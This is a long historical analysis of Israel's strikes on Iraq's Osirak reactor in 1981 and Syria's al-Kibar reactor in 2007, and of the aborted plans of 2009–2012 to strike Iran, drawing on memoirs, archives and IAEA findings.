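Iraq would then have had to separate the plutonium. Betts argues in *The Osirak fallacy* (2006) that bombing the reactor was "practically superfluous" because Iraq had made no move towards the reprocessing plant it would have needed to do this on a significant scale. This understates what Iraq had, because Italy was supplying shielded laboratories, known as hot cells, where technicians could have processed small amounts.

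This helps explain why estimates in 1981 put an Iraqi bomb anywhere from one year to ten years away. The one-year forecast, from Israeli intelligence, could hold only if the reactor made plutonium at the rate Israel estimated, Iraq had plenty of fuel, inspectors noticed nothing, and a bomb design was ready. Iraq's scientists had still not finished a design ten years later. Peres wrote to Begin that the deadlines in the Israeli estimates were unrealistic, and he was right about the short ones.

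### What Saddam wanted

The evidence that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb is much stronger than the evidence that he was about to get one. Reiter reports that in September 1975 Saddam publicly presented the French purchase as a first step towards an Arab bomb, whatever its declared purpose. When France offered Caramel, a less enriched substitute, Iraq insisted on weapons-grade fuel. American officials thought Iraq at least wanted the option of building a bomb, as Lewis had told Begin.

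*Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki, 2011) concludes from captured records that Saddam Hussein saw a bomb mainly as an instrument of offence. He expected Israel to answer any Arab invasion with a nuclear threat. He reasoned that if Iraq could threaten Israeli cities in return, the two threats would cancel out, and the larger Arab armies could fight a long conventional war to win back the land Israel took in 1967. In 1978 he told officers that Iraq would "make the conventional armies fight without using the atom". In March 1979 he told senior officials that "we only want one weapon", according to *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2011). The same essay argues that these records make a better case for the Israeli raid than Israeli officials could have made at the time.

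They are good evidence that Israel had reason to fear an Iraqi bomb, but weaker evidence about the reactor, because in the March 1979 meeting Saddam proposed to get the weapon from the Soviet Union. Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his own scientists to build one, but this comes from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whose reliability others have attacked. Saddam's son-in-law, who defected in 1995, called Hamza a "professional liar". The Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Senior Advisors Following the Israeli Attack* (1981) catalogues a recording from October 1981 in which Saddam explained why he was pursuing nuclear weapons, but by then the raid had given him a new reason.

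At least two accounts deny that Iraq had a weapons program in June 1981. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to find that the raid set off a covert program "that did not previously exist". Imad Khadduri, who worked as a nuclear scientist in Iraq, also says the program began with the raid, though Reiter thinks he is probably exaggerating. Both sides could be partly right, since a ruler can want a bomb, and buy equipment that might help make one, years before he organises people to build it.

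Israel did little to show that Iraq had gone further than this. When Washington asked for specific intelligence about weapons work at the site, Israel replied with vague worst-case scenarios, according to the American papers that Daragahi describes. American officials found no sign of the secret bunker that Israel claimed lay under the reactor. Gruemm thought the Israelis meant the vault that held the control-rod machinery. A thick concrete slab and a steel plate shielded the vault from the reactor above, so nobody could have made plutonium there.

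### Whether anyone would have noticed

While Iraq held less than a bomb's worth of uranium, the IAEA inspected the site two or three times a year. Gruemm planned inspections every two weeks once more fuel arrived, and automatic cameras later. Inspectors would be able to see changes to the core through the water. French technicians would also stay on site and file daily reports, under an agreement that ran until 1989. Reiter adds that making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required moving highly radioactive rods, each weighing up to 20 kilograms, about 1,200 times. It would also have used far more fuel than research did, so France would have noticed and stopped deliveries.

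The physicist Richard Wilson, who visited the bombed reactor, later told a journalist that Iraq could not have been developing a weapon there and challenged any scientist to show how it could have, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Gruemm's calculations show how it might have been done. He argued that inspectors would "certainly" have caught it, but that claim is easier to doubt because it depends on people and procedures.

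Gruemm was defending his own department, and much of what he described was still only planned. The IAEA had not yet agreed on detailed inspection arrangements with Iraq, and Roger Richter, a former agency official, told a congressional committee that they made no provision for cameras. *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector* states that only Soviet and Hungarian inspectors had visited Iraq since 1976 and that the rules required them to give notice. Reiter answers that the agency would very likely have installed cameras before the reactor started up, and that Richter had never worked on Iraq.

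After the Iranian air raid of September 1980, Iraq kept inspectors out for months. Reiter writes that some French technicians stayed and could still reach the uranium fuel. But Lewis told Begin that December that the technicians still in the Baghdad area had no access to the site, although they believed nobody had touched the uranium. Inspectors returned in January 1981, working at night under a blackout and partly by flashlight, and accounted for all of it. Still, the period when foreigners could not check gave an Israeli prime minister reasonable cause to worry about relying on inspections.

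The Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman made a better argument than the critics of the inspections. He accepted that inspections worked as long as a state respected them, but pointed out that a state could expel the inspectors or leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty at three months' notice. Gruemm conceded that detection alone was not enough and that the real deterrent was the Security Council's response. France's control of the fuel reduced the danger Ne'eman described. If Iraq had broken the agreement in its first years, it would have been left with a reactor it could not refuel and too little plutonium for a bomb. The danger would have grown if fuel had accumulated at the site, but France told the Americans it would send only one load at a time.

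### The program after 1981

The raid killed at least ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. It wrecked the large reactor but left the small one and all the highly enriched uranium intact. In November 1981 inspectors counted 39 fuel assemblies, all that had been delivered.

Iraq wanted France to build a replacement. A British telegram from Baghdad that December, reproduced in *Pages 28-29 from FCO 84179* (2023), reported that talks were slow because the Iraqis seemed unsure where to put the reactor and what fuel they wanted. Around the same time, France decided to supply only Caramel, a fuel it was developing with an enrichment of just 7%. It never rebuilt the reactor, even though Saudi Arabia had offered to help pay. The raid may have made the French stricter, but Mitterrand had promised tighter controls before it, so France might have switched to the safer fuel anyway.

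Meanwhile Saddam turned to secret work. In September 1981 he released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. According to Jafar's memoir, Saddam asked why Israel could have nuclear weapons when Iraq could not, and told him to build one in secret. Jafar persuaded him to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that leaving would reveal Iraq's intentions and that it was better to "stay inside and learn how to deceive them". Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their factories. The IAEA kept inspecting the declared site at Tuwaitha twice a year, and according to Thome (1992), who was on the team that later dismantled the program, the agency's knowledge went no further.

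According to Reiter, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards. These figures come from Hamza and Jafar, who both had reasons to make the later program sound impressive. The figures also measure staff and spending rather than progress toward a bomb, and enrichment requires more of both than buying a finished reactor. If the raid forced Iraq onto a harder route, staff and spending would have risen even as Iraq got further from a bomb.

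Braut-Hegghammer finds that the raid both slowed Iraq's nuclear program and strengthened its drive for a weapon. Iraq had to take a more difficult and slower technical route and ran the program very inefficiently, yet stood on the threshold of a weapons capability ten years later. The CIA-led survey of Iraqi weapons after the 2003 invasion, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), also linked the secret enrichment program to the loss of the reactor, but dated the program to the mid-1980s. On that dating, Iraq had no reactor and little to replace it for several years after the raid. State Department analysts had already written in August 1981 that the raid had set the program back temporarily but might have heightened Saddam's interest in a weapon.

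### Whether the raid bought time

Ford credits the raid with delaying Iraq's program by at least five to ten years, and Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed as many as fifteen. On this view, the raid only had to delay the program until Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990, because the war that followed brought in inspectors with far greater powers, who found and dismantled the program. Kenneth Pollack, a former American official, has called the raid "just enough of a delay".

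Jeremy Tamsett, whose 2004 article Reiter considers the best defence of the raid, argues that Iraq could not solve the supply and engineering problems of enrichment. Iraq had one working centrifuge by August 1990. Jafar expected enough enriched uranium for a bomb in 1993 or 1994, and the former inspector David Albright estimated enough for two bombs by 1995. Tamsett assumes that without the raid the reactor would have produced 25 kilograms of plutonium a year. That is more than any estimate in the table, and the fuel supply alone makes it very hard to believe.

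Critics of the raid disagree about its effect. Betts says that Iraq was "very close" to a weapon nine years after the raid, and that the raid may have sped up its program. Reiter thinks Iraq would probably have had no bomb by 1991 with or without the raid, because its scientists had not mastered the explosive lenses, the neutron source or a warhead small enough to deliver. If Reiter is right, the raid made little difference to whether Saddam had a weapon in the Gulf War, although it could still have changed what he would have had by 1995.

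Defenders who say the raid bought time must assume that Iraq would have cheated successfully at Osirak, or expelled the French and kept enough fuel, and would then have solved the design problems sooner than it did. They also rely on the Kuwait war, which the raid did not cause and nobody in Begin's cabinet could have foreseen. Critics must assume that French and IAEA controls would have held through eight years of war with Iran, and that Saddam would not have started a secret program anyway while the reactor ran under inspection. The fuel arithmetic and the French precautions support the critics' first assumption, at least for the early 1980s, but Saddam's remarks from the 1970s make the second doubtful.

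Saddam's actions in 1990 help the bombing's defenders more than anything known in 1981. After invading Kuwait, he began a crash program to take the French uranium from under IAEA inspection, combine it with other reactor fuel and make one bomb. Some UN inspectors thought it might have succeeded by mid-1991, though Reiter doubts this. Once Saddam expected a war, the threat of a fuel cut-off evidently no longer restrained him. A working Osirak might by then have given him more material to seize, if France had kept supplying weapons-grade fuel or if Iraq had hidden some plutonium. But the uranium he planned to use had been in Iraq since June 1980, and the Israeli bombing had left it intact.

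## The 2007 strike on Syria's reactor and the silence that followed

Israel was able to watch Iraq's Osirak reactor for six years before bombing it, because Iraq had bought it openly. Syria built its reactor in secret, and Israel had proof of it for only six months before the raid of 6 September 2007. In that time Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked the United States to bomb the reactor, quarrelled with his defence minister over the date, and won an almost unanimous vote for an Israeli attack. Israel did not admit to the raid until 2018.

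### Finding the reactor

According to *Israel Confirms 2007 Attack on Syrian Nuclear Reactor* (Gil, 2018), Syria put up the building in the desert near Deir ez-Zor around 2002, and North Koreans began turning it into a reactor in 2004. Israel's military intelligence, Aman, noticed it only in the summer of 2006. Its chief, Amos Yadlin, took the suspicion to Olmert without proof, and by November his analysts thought the site probably had a nuclear purpose. *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor* (Wertman, 2022), which draws on interviews with Olmert, Yadlin and other participants, reports that Mossad's director, Meir Dagan, dismissed the idea because he didn't think Syria had the knowledge or organisation to build a reactor, let alone hide one from Israel. Yadlin, quoted by Israel Hayom (2018), said that Mossad then searched in several countries and found nothing.

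The proof came in early March 2007, when Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy agency, went to Vienna for a meeting. Mossad copied the contents of his computer, reportedly after breaking into the apartment where he had left it. The Israelis now had photographs from inside the building, which showed North Korean workers and what looked like a copy of the reactor at Yongbyon, where North Korea makes plutonium for its bombs. Gil dates the photographs to 2006, but in Wertman's chronology Mossad doubted that there was a reactor until the Vienna operation, so March 2007 is more likely.

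The reactor's gas-cooled graphite design was good evidence that it was meant to make plutonium for weapons. Such a reactor can run on natural uranium because graphite absorbs few neutrons, and it makes plutonium in its own fuel, without the added uranium that Osirak would have needed. The American non-proliferation database entry *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*, from NTI, puts the alleged output at enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year.

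Dagan briefed Olmert on 13 March. In a review of the Israeli press, Davidovich's *Blast from the past* quotes Olmert's memoir, which says an aide interrupted the meeting because a television channel was about to report suspicions that the prime minister had steered a tender to a friend. Olmert told the aide to tell the channel to go to hell. A small team under Yaakov Amidror, a former head of Aman's research division, then checked the findings and advised Olmert to destroy the reactor without delay.

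Intelligence officers were alarmed at how late they had found the reactor. One veteran told Haaretz the detection "happened completely by chance". Amos Harel and Aluf Benn, whose Haaretz investigation appears in BICOM's *Comment and Opinion*, report that several top intelligence people considered the late discovery the worst failure since the surprise Arab attack of 1973.

### Asking Bush to bomb it

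The reactor stood less than a kilometre from the Euphrates, and Israel's atomic energy committee estimated that bombing it once it was running would endanger millions of people. The army advised Olmert to strike by September or October, before the reactor started and before winter weather could hamper a war with Syria.

Israeli leaders feared a war with Syria above all. Unlike Iraq in 1981, Syria bordered Israel, and it had missiles and chemical weapons. In the summer of 2006 Israel had fought Hezbollah, Syria's Lebanese ally, for 34 days under constant rocket fire. Many Israelis regarded that war as a failure, and an official commission was still investigating it.

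Olmert thought Syria would be less likely to retaliate if the United States dropped the bombs, and that an American strike would also warn Iran. In mid-April he sent Dagan to Washington, and soon afterwards he called President George W. Bush and asked him to bomb the reactor. But Yadlin, the air force commander Eliezer Shkedi and most of the general staff thought Israel should confront Syria itself.

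Olmert consulted the Americans before most of his own ministers. He had told the foreign minister, Tzipi Livni, and the defence minister, Amir Peretz, in March, but the security cabinet learned of the reactor only in late April or early May. He told Wertman that more than a dozen ministers were more likely to leak the secret than a few American officials. Once they knew, the ministers also hoped that Bush would strike the reactor. Olmert also told the opposition leader, Benjamin Netanyahu, who said on Israeli television about two weeks after the raid that he had known from the start and had given his backing.

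In Washington, the CIA compared the photographs with satellite images and agreed that the building was a reactor, though it doubted that Syria had a weapons program. That doubt mattered to Bush, who had invaded Iraq four years earlier over weapons that turned out not to exist. Only Vice President Dick Cheney argued for bombing. Defence Secretary Robert Gates and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice feared a regional war and wanted to expose the reactor and press Syria to give it up. Gates even suggested warning Olmert that an Israeli strike might endanger Israel's whole relationship with the United States. Rice was also preparing a Middle East peace conference and taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear program, and a strike might have wrecked both.

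Bush gave Olmert his answer by telephone on 13 July, offering to send Rice to Israel for a joint press conference demanding that Syria dismantle the reactor. Assad would then have known that Israel had found it, and it would have been much harder for him to hide an attack afterwards. Olmert refused. He recalls telling Bush that he was "surprised and disappointed", while Elliott Abrams, Bush's deputy national security adviser, remembered him saying more bluntly, "If you don't bomb, we will." Olmert says that Bush then promised not to get in Israel's way and to keep his officials quiet. Bush says in his memoir that he gave no green light, according to Protothema's *Israel goes public on 2007 destruction of suspected Syrian reactor, warns region* (2018). Both accounts can be right, since Bush could decline to stop Israel without approving the strike.

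### Olmert against Barak

Peretz lost the Labour party leadership in June to Ehud Barak, a former prime minister and chief of staff, who replaced him as defence minister within days. Barak agreed that Israel had to destroy the reactor but rejected the date Olmert and the generals wanted.

Barak explained that neither of the plans he inherited was adequate. One was discreet enough to avoid a war but might leave the reactor standing, and the other would destroy it but make a war quite likely. He told the planners to produce a better one. He also considered Olmert reckless and feared that he would drag Israel into a second uncontrolled war within a year. Shaul Mofaz, another former chief of staff in the cabinet, supported Barak.

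Olmert, Dagan, the army command and most of the security cabinet thought waiting was more dangerous because the reactor might start. Barak replied that if Israel had discovered the reactor only after it was running, it would have bombed it anyway. Olmert conceded that this might be true, but said the world would then blame Israel for missing its chance to strike earlier.

The quarrel came into the open at the security cabinet meeting on 1 August. When the head of the army's planning division began reading the army's recommendation to strike as soon as possible, Barak ordered him not to speak. Olmert took the general's notes and read them to the ministers himself.

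Yadlin and some others suspected that Barak was waiting for Olmert to fall. The Lebanon war commission had published a scathing interim report on 30 April, and its final report might force Olmert out and leave Barak to take credit for the raid. Shkedi found this hard to believe of a man with Barak's record. The scheme would also have been risky, because the final report appeared only in January 2008 and the army expected in 2007 that the reactor would start towards the end of that year. A delay long enough to bring Olmert down might have meant bombing a running reactor. Barak had said that Israel could do this, which explains why colleagues became suspicious. But he voted for the strike on 5 September and approved it that night, with Olmert still in office. The raid also met both conditions he had set, although Wertman does not establish that Barak's objections produced the better plan.

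Almost everything known about the quarrel comes from participants' memoirs and interviews. The army, Mossad and Shin Bet all recommended moving quickly, which supports Olmert's version.

### The vote of 5 September

Olmert argued his case again on 8 August, at a meeting that Isaac Herzog, then the welfare minister, regarded as the turning point. Olmert quoted a recent public boast by Bashar al-Assad that the regional balance of power would change within months. By the end of August, commandos had also brought back soil from the site with traces of uranium, which the Israelis took as a sign that the reactor was about to start. The traces were better evidence that the site was nuclear than of when the reactor would start, and the army's own forecast, published in 2018 and quoted by WGBH (2018), still put the start some weeks away.

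On 4 September, Israel's embassy in Washington reported that an American reporter had asked about a reactor in Syria. Assad could strengthen his defences if the story appeared, so the army's chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, told the security cabinet the next day that the air force had to strike that night.

It is unclear how much danger the ministers thought they were accepting. Wertman writes that Ashkenazi rated the chance of war as low. Yaakov Katz, who wrote a book on the raid, says in The Jerusalem Post that Ashkenazi told the cabinet there was at least a 50% chance that Syria and Hezbollah would retaliate with force. The estimates may come from different meetings, or Ashkenazi may have expected some retaliation but not a full war.

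The ministers approved the strike and left its form and timing to Olmert, Barak and Livni. Avi Dichter, the internal security minister, abstained because he wanted the full committee to make the final decision, including when to strike. Begin had largely chosen the timing of the 1981 strike on Iraq's reactor alone. The other ministers ignored Dichter's objection, and the three approved the raid as soon as the meeting ended. Shortly after midnight, eight aircraft dropped 17 or 24 tons of bombs, depending on the account, and split the reactor in half. Olmert then telephoned Bush and told him that "something that existed doesn't exist anymore".

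### Why Israel kept quiet

Silence had been part of Israel's planning since the spring. Syria had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and concealed the reactor from the IAEA, so if Assad protested, he would have to explain what Israel had bombed. If Israel boasted, he would face humiliation at home and pressure to hit back. If neither government mentioned a reactor, he could pretend that nothing much had happened. Yadlin's INSS paper calls this "room for denial". The pilots had orders not to shoot down Syrian aircraft unless they interfered. *4 Highlights from Israel's Secret Operation in Syria*, published by Code and Dagger, relays a Haaretz report quoting a warning to ministers that anyone who went "running to television" risked causing a war.

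Israel's silence gave Assad a way to avoid retaliating, and he took it. Syria's news agency said that air defences had driven off Israeli planes, which had dropped munitions in the desert and done no damage. Three weeks later Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building, while his ambassador to the UN insisted that it had bombed nothing. These accounts contradicted each other, but none obliged Syria to fight.

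Israeli officials credit the silence with preventing a war. It probably helped in the first days, but it is unlikely to have been the only reason Syria held back. Foreign newspapers named Israel almost at once, Netanyahu spoke about the strike on television, and American intelligence officials briefed Congress in April 2008 about the reactor and Israel's part in destroying it. Syria still did not retaliate, perhaps because Assad judged that he would lose a war. Silence was nonetheless an easy precaution for Israel, and it would have been foolish to test how much humiliation Assad could bear.

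Israel's silence also made it easier for other governments to say little. The Security Council had unanimously condemned the Osirak raid, but it did not debate the 2007 attack, and most Arab states said little. Chachko (2018), in *The Al-Kibar Strike*, cautions against reading this as acceptance of preventive strikes, because North Korea's involvement and Syria's concealment had left Assad with few defenders. She also rejects the suggestion that Israel kept quiet because it thought the raid illegal, since the participants all attribute the silence to fear of escalation. Israel has never published a legal justification for the raid.

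The silence also left room for diplomacy with Assad. In February 2007, before the Vienna operation, Olmert had asked Turkey's prime minister to find out whether Assad would hold secret talks. Assad agreed two months later, when Olmert was already planning to destroy the reactor. In May 2008, eight months after the raid, Israel and Syria announced indirect peace talks through Turkey.

### Whether Olmert did it for votes

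Olmert had strong reasons to want a success. He was under criminal investigation and facing calls to resign over the Lebanon war. A mid-June 2007 poll projected that his party, Kadima, would fall from 29 seats to 11, while Barak's Labour would rise from 19 to 29. The poll measured support for parties rather than approval of Olmert, and because it preceded the raid, it shows only how weak he was beforehand.

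Olmert's conduct is hard to explain as a search for votes. He first asked the United States to destroy the reactor, which would have left him no Israeli success to claim. He then chose a plan that prevented him from publicly claiming the raid, and no election was due until 2010. Failure, or a second bad war in two years, would almost certainly have ended his political career. Begin ran similar risks in 1981, but he publicised the Osirak raid after it succeeded, in the middle of an election campaign.

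However, the silence is limited evidence that the prime minister did not act for political gain. Israelis learned from foreign reports within days what their air force had done, and a prime minister can benefit from an open secret. His request to Bush and his rivals' agreement are stronger evidence. Barak and Netanyahu both wanted his job, and both thought the reactor had to be destroyed. Another prime minister would probably have bombed it too, perhaps a few weeks later.

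Domestic politics affected how the government made its decision more than the decision itself. David Makovsky, who wrote an early account of the raid for The New Yorker, told The Jerusalem Post in *Fmr. JPost editor* that Olmert had taken to heart the complaints about how he ran the Lebanon war. The months of consultation, the outside team of experts and the repeated cabinet meetings support this. Olmert's rivalry with Barak, however, nearly delayed the government when its advisers thought it had no time to spare.

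Any help the raid gave Olmert was not enough to keep him in office. In July 2008 he announced that he would step down because of the corruption investigations. In the February 2009 election, Kadima, led by Livni, won 28 seats and Barak's Labour won 13.

### The censor and the fight for credit

For more than ten years, Israel's military censor, an army office that can ban the publication of security information, let Israeli journalists describe the raid only by attributing it to "foreign reports". Ynet's *Behind Military Censor's decision to authorize publication of reactor bombing* explains that officials feared an official admission, even years later, would corner Assad. The High Court rejected petitions against the ban, but in its last ruling, about two years before the disclosure, it hinted that the state should reconsider and gave it six months to do so.

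The censor lifted the ban on 21 March 2018 because of two memoirs. Olmert, who had since gone to prison for corruption, and Barak both wanted to write about the raid, and a committee of ministers under the justice minister, Ayelet Shaked, cleared their books. Olmert's was due out the next day. Many commentators saw the timing as a message to Iran, and the army presented the raid as a warning to others. But a security official told Ynet that the politicians had made no decision beyond approving the books.

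The argument over credit began the same day. Olmert and Barak gave rival accounts of the summer of 2007. The intelligence agencies also had competing claims, since Aman had suspected a reactor when Mossad doubted it, but Mossad had then found the proof. Dagan had died in 2016, and Tamir Pardo, his successor as head of Mossad, stressed the failure, saying that Syria had built the reactor "under our noses" for years. Livni called the squabbling "small-time politics". Begin and Peres had fought over the raid on Iraq's reactor three weeks before an election, but Olmert and Barak were both out of office by the time the public could hear their accounts.

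### What the inspectors found

Assad refused to let the IAEA visit the site until June 2008. Inspectors found traces of uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli munitions, and Syria then refused to let the inspectors return. In May 2011 the agency told its board that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It could not be more definite because its inspectors had visited only once, after Syria had cleared the site. The board then found Syria in breach of its obligations. In 2013 Al Jazeera reported that rebels who had captured the site found Scud missiles and no sign of a reactor.

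Assad fell in December 2024, and the new Syrian government let IAEA inspectors back in. In August 2026 they saw newly excavated cooling systems at Deir ez-Zor that were consistent with a reactor. They also confirmed that Syria had run a plant to make the fuel and verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at a site that Syria had reported in July. *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026) reports, from the agency's confidential findings, that 55 tonnes of this was fuel rods. The reactor at Yongbyon holds about 50 tonnes, so Syria had roughly enough for one full load. The IAEA also linked another location to "planned reprocessing activities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

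The CIA had doubts in 2007 because it had found neither a fuel plant nor a reprocessing plant. Inspectors have now confirmed that there was a fuel plant, and have evidence that Syria at least planned a reprocessing plant. Murphy (2026) reports in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, described the reactor as "almost completed" and of a type very efficient at making material for weapons. Grossi added that intentions "cannot be judged". An inspector is right to be cautious, but a secret copy of North Korea's plutonium reactor is hard to explain as anything but a step towards a bomb.

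The discovery also shows that the raid left uranium in Syria, where it stayed hidden until 2026, through a civil war in which the Islamic State held the ruins of the reactor for a time. Unlike the uranium that survived at Osirak, Syria's fuel was of little use for a weapon without a reactor.

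## Iran, 2009 to 2012: the strike that security chiefs opposed

Benjamin Netanyahu became prime minister again on 31 March 2009 and kept Ehud Barak as defence minister. Barak had argued for delaying a strike on Syria's reactor in 2007, but he wanted to act quickly against Iran. By his account, he and Netanyahu tried to arrange an air strike on Iran's nuclear sites in 2010, 2011 and 2012. They never carried one out. The security chiefs opposed them, some of their fellow ministers had doubts, and the United States worked hard to stop them.

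Most of the story comes from participants in the dispute, who told it after falling out. The Israeli television programme *Uvda* reported the events of 2010 in November 2012. In August 2015 Israel's Channel 2 played recordings that Barak had made for a book about himself. Ynet's *Barak* reports that he tried to prevent the broadcast but the military censor allowed it. Barak told CNN that the recordings were genuine. In them he blames nearly everyone except himself, so his version needs checking against the others.

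In May 2008 Olmert had already asked President Bush to approve an attack on Iran, and Bush reportedly refused, according to *Restraining an Ally* (Sobelman, 2018), a study based partly on interviews with Israeli and American officials. Israel also wanted bunker-busting bombs. Gates, the defence secretary, advised Bush to reject Israel's arms requests, arguing that granting them would give a foreign government the initiative over vital American interests. That June, more than a hundred Israeli aircraft took part in an exercise in which the fighters flew 862 nautical miles. Gates noticed that Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz was 860 nautical miles from the Israeli airfield.

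### Barak's "zone of immunity"

In September 2009 President Barack Obama revealed that Iran was building a second enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom. Iran was fortifying Fordow so heavily that Israel's bombs would soon be unable to destroy it. Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, called this the "zone of immunity". In November 2011 he said Iran would enter it in less than a year, "probably three-quarters".

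The zone depended on the limits of Israel's air force rather than on how close Iran was to a bomb. The United States had heavier bombs and the aircraft to carry them, so it could wait longer. Netanyahu described this difference as an American clock and an Israeli clock. Leon Panetta, Obama's defence secretary, told Barak that Israel could give Iran only "a black eye", while the United States could "deliver the knockout punch".

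Obama answered that Israel should rely on the United States, which would act if it saw Iran start to build a weapon. Barak came to accept that the Americans could destroy the plants, but doubted that any president would order it. "There are no future contracts in statesmanship," he recalled telling Obama. He also feared that once Israel could no longer attack, Washington would have less reason to listen to it.

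Begin had also argued that time to strike was running out, but nobody could have bombed Osirak safely once it was operating. If Israel had missed its deadline in 2012, it would have depended on the United States, which could still have attacked. The argument for striking early therefore rested on how far Israel could trust the United States.

Small Wars Journal's *Will Israel Attack Iran?* (2012) lists three questions that Barak himself put to the journalist Ronen Bergman as a test for a strike. He asked whether Israel could do enough damage to cause a major delay and withstand the counterattack, whether it had at least tacit American support, and whether it had exhausted every other means. Israel never had the American support, and the security chiefs disputed that it met the other two conditions.

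### 2010: the order to raise readiness

The first attempt came in 2010, at the end of a meeting of seven senior ministers. According to Ynet's *Was Israel on verge of war in 2010?*, Ashkenazi and Dagan, who still headed the army and Mossad, were about to leave the room when Netanyahu ordered them to prepare for a possible strike. He used the code word "P Plus", which meant a high state of readiness.

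Ashkenazi protested that this was not something to do "if you're not sure you want to follow through". People close to him said he feared the preparations could lead to war, because Iran might see the alert, conclude that Israel was about to attack, and act first. Dagan told Netanyahu and Barak that only the cabinet could legally decide to go to war, and later accused them of "trying to hijack a war". Yuval Diskin, the head of Shin Bet, also opposed a strike and was troubled that the security cabinet had not discussed one. Netanyahu and Barak backed down.

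Barak and Ashkenazi have disagreed ever since about whether the army was ready. Barak says Ashkenazi told them the army lacked the capability. Ashkenazi replied that "the army was ready for a strike", but that he had called a strike at that time "a strategic mistake". Inter Press Service's *Netanyahu's 2010 Order Was Not a Move to War on Iran* (2012), an analysis by the journalist Gareth Porter, cites an Israeli newspaper report that in February 2011 Ashkenazi told America's top military officer that Israel had "no military option". Ashkenazi may have meant that the air force could reach Iran and bomb it, but could not do enough damage to justify the war that would follow.

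### 2011: the ministers who changed their minds

In 2011, Benny Gantz replaced Ashkenazi, Tamir Pardo replaced Dagan, and Diskin left. Barak says in the recordings that Gantz told them the army had the capability but reminded them of "all the limitations, all the risks". Netanyahu, Barak and the foreign minister, Avigdor Lieberman, favoured a strike. They planned to take the proposal to a forum of eight senior ministers and then to the full cabinet.

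Netanyahu was supposed to have secured the votes of Moshe Ya'alon, the strategic affairs minister, and Yuval Steinitz, the finance minister. But when Gantz presented the difficulties, including possible casualties, Barak saw the two ministers "melting". By his account, three other members of the forum of eight supported a strike, so these two would have made a majority. He thought Netanyahu had either failed to prepare them or misjudged what they had told him.

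Steinitz refused to confirm or deny this, and Barak had an interest in embarrassing two ministers who by 2015 were taking a hard line on Iran. *Israeli Defense Officials Say Country's Military Capabilities Have Improved Since 2012 Talk* (Daoud, 2015) reports that defence officials condemned Barak for portraying the army and some ministers as hesitant. But Netanyahu's later explanation matches Barak's on the main point. In 2019 he told The New York Times that he had come close to attacking in 2012, and said, "If I'd had a majority, I would have done it." The Jerusalem Post's *Netanyahu was close to attacking Iran in 2012 despite Obama* quotes him adding, "Unequivocally."

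Pardo said in 2018 that Netanyahu had ordered preparations in 2011 for an attack within 15 days, according to Associated Press' *Ex-Israeli spy chief*. Like Dagan before him, Pardo asked who had the authority to start a war, and he consulted legal advisers to make sure the order was legal.

### 2012: the exercise and the American election

In January 2012 Barak asked Panetta to postpone a joint exercise planned for May. Panetta wanted two weeks' warning of any attack on Iran, and Barak refused to promise even 24 hours, though he said Israel would give enough notice to protect American soldiers. In the recordings he says, "We planned to do it," and explains that the exercise interfered. Presumably he did not want American troops in Israel when the bombing began, since Iran might have treated them as participants. The Americans agreed to a new date shortly before the November presidential election,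 but Barak found that inconvenient "for the same reasons".

The election could also have helped Israel. Barak recalls that a confidant of Netanyahu approached him that summer about striking two weeks before the vote, when Obama would feel "compelled to support Israel's action". Barak called this a political trap for the president. American officials had feared a strike before the vote, and William Burns, then deputy secretary of state, told Sobelman that they thought Netanyahu saw his leverage as greatest at that time.

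In September, without telling Netanyahu, Barak told Obama through Rahm Emanuel, an ally of the president, that he no longer favoured a strike. On 27 September Netanyahu held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a "red line" that Iran must not cross. He said that Iran would reach the critical stage the next spring or summer, which put off any strike until well after the American election.

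There is little evidence that an Israeli election influenced the plans in either direction, though one might have affected the timing. In May 2012, when Israel seemed to be heading for an early vote, Katz considered in The Jerusalem Post whether Netanyahu might order a strike before the election, as Begin had in 1981. He noted that Iraq had not hit back, while Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas probably would, so a strike could lose Netanyahu the election even if it destroyed its targets.

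### What the chiefs argued

Dagan made the strongest public case against a strike. He believed it would delay Iran's program only briefly and would probably start a war with Hezbollah and Hamas. The distance to Iran would limit how many sorties Israel could fly and how long its aircraft could stay over their targets, and Iran had probably prepared for an attack by building spare capacity. *Israel's Security Nexus as Strategic Restraint*, an academic article on the dispute, reports that he also worried that attacking alone would estrange the United States, on whose military and diplomatic support Israel relied. Olmert made the same point more bluntly by asking whose jets and bombs Israel would be using.

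Others questioned whether a strike was urgent. In April 2012 Gantz said in interviews that sanctions were working and that he expected Iran's leaders to decide against building a bomb. Netanyahu and Barak publicly contradicted him on sanctions. In an October 2012 assessment that leaked in 2015, Mossad wrote that Iran was "not performing the activity necessary to produce weapons". Dagan also thought Israel had time, because Mossad's covert work, including the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, was slowing the program without a war.

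The security chiefs did not rule out force. Early in 2012 Ashkenazi said that Israel "must also rely on itself", which +972 Magazine's *Tenderizing the opposition to war with Iran* took as a sign that he no longer sided with Dagan. Yadlin, who had left military intelligence in 2010, thought that Israel could manage much of the diplomatic damage, but wanted an understanding with Washington first. In September 2012 he warned that Israel's "legitimacy battery is almost empty". Diskin said in April 2012 that he did not trust Netanyahu and Barak to lead a war with Iran because they acted on "messianic feelings".

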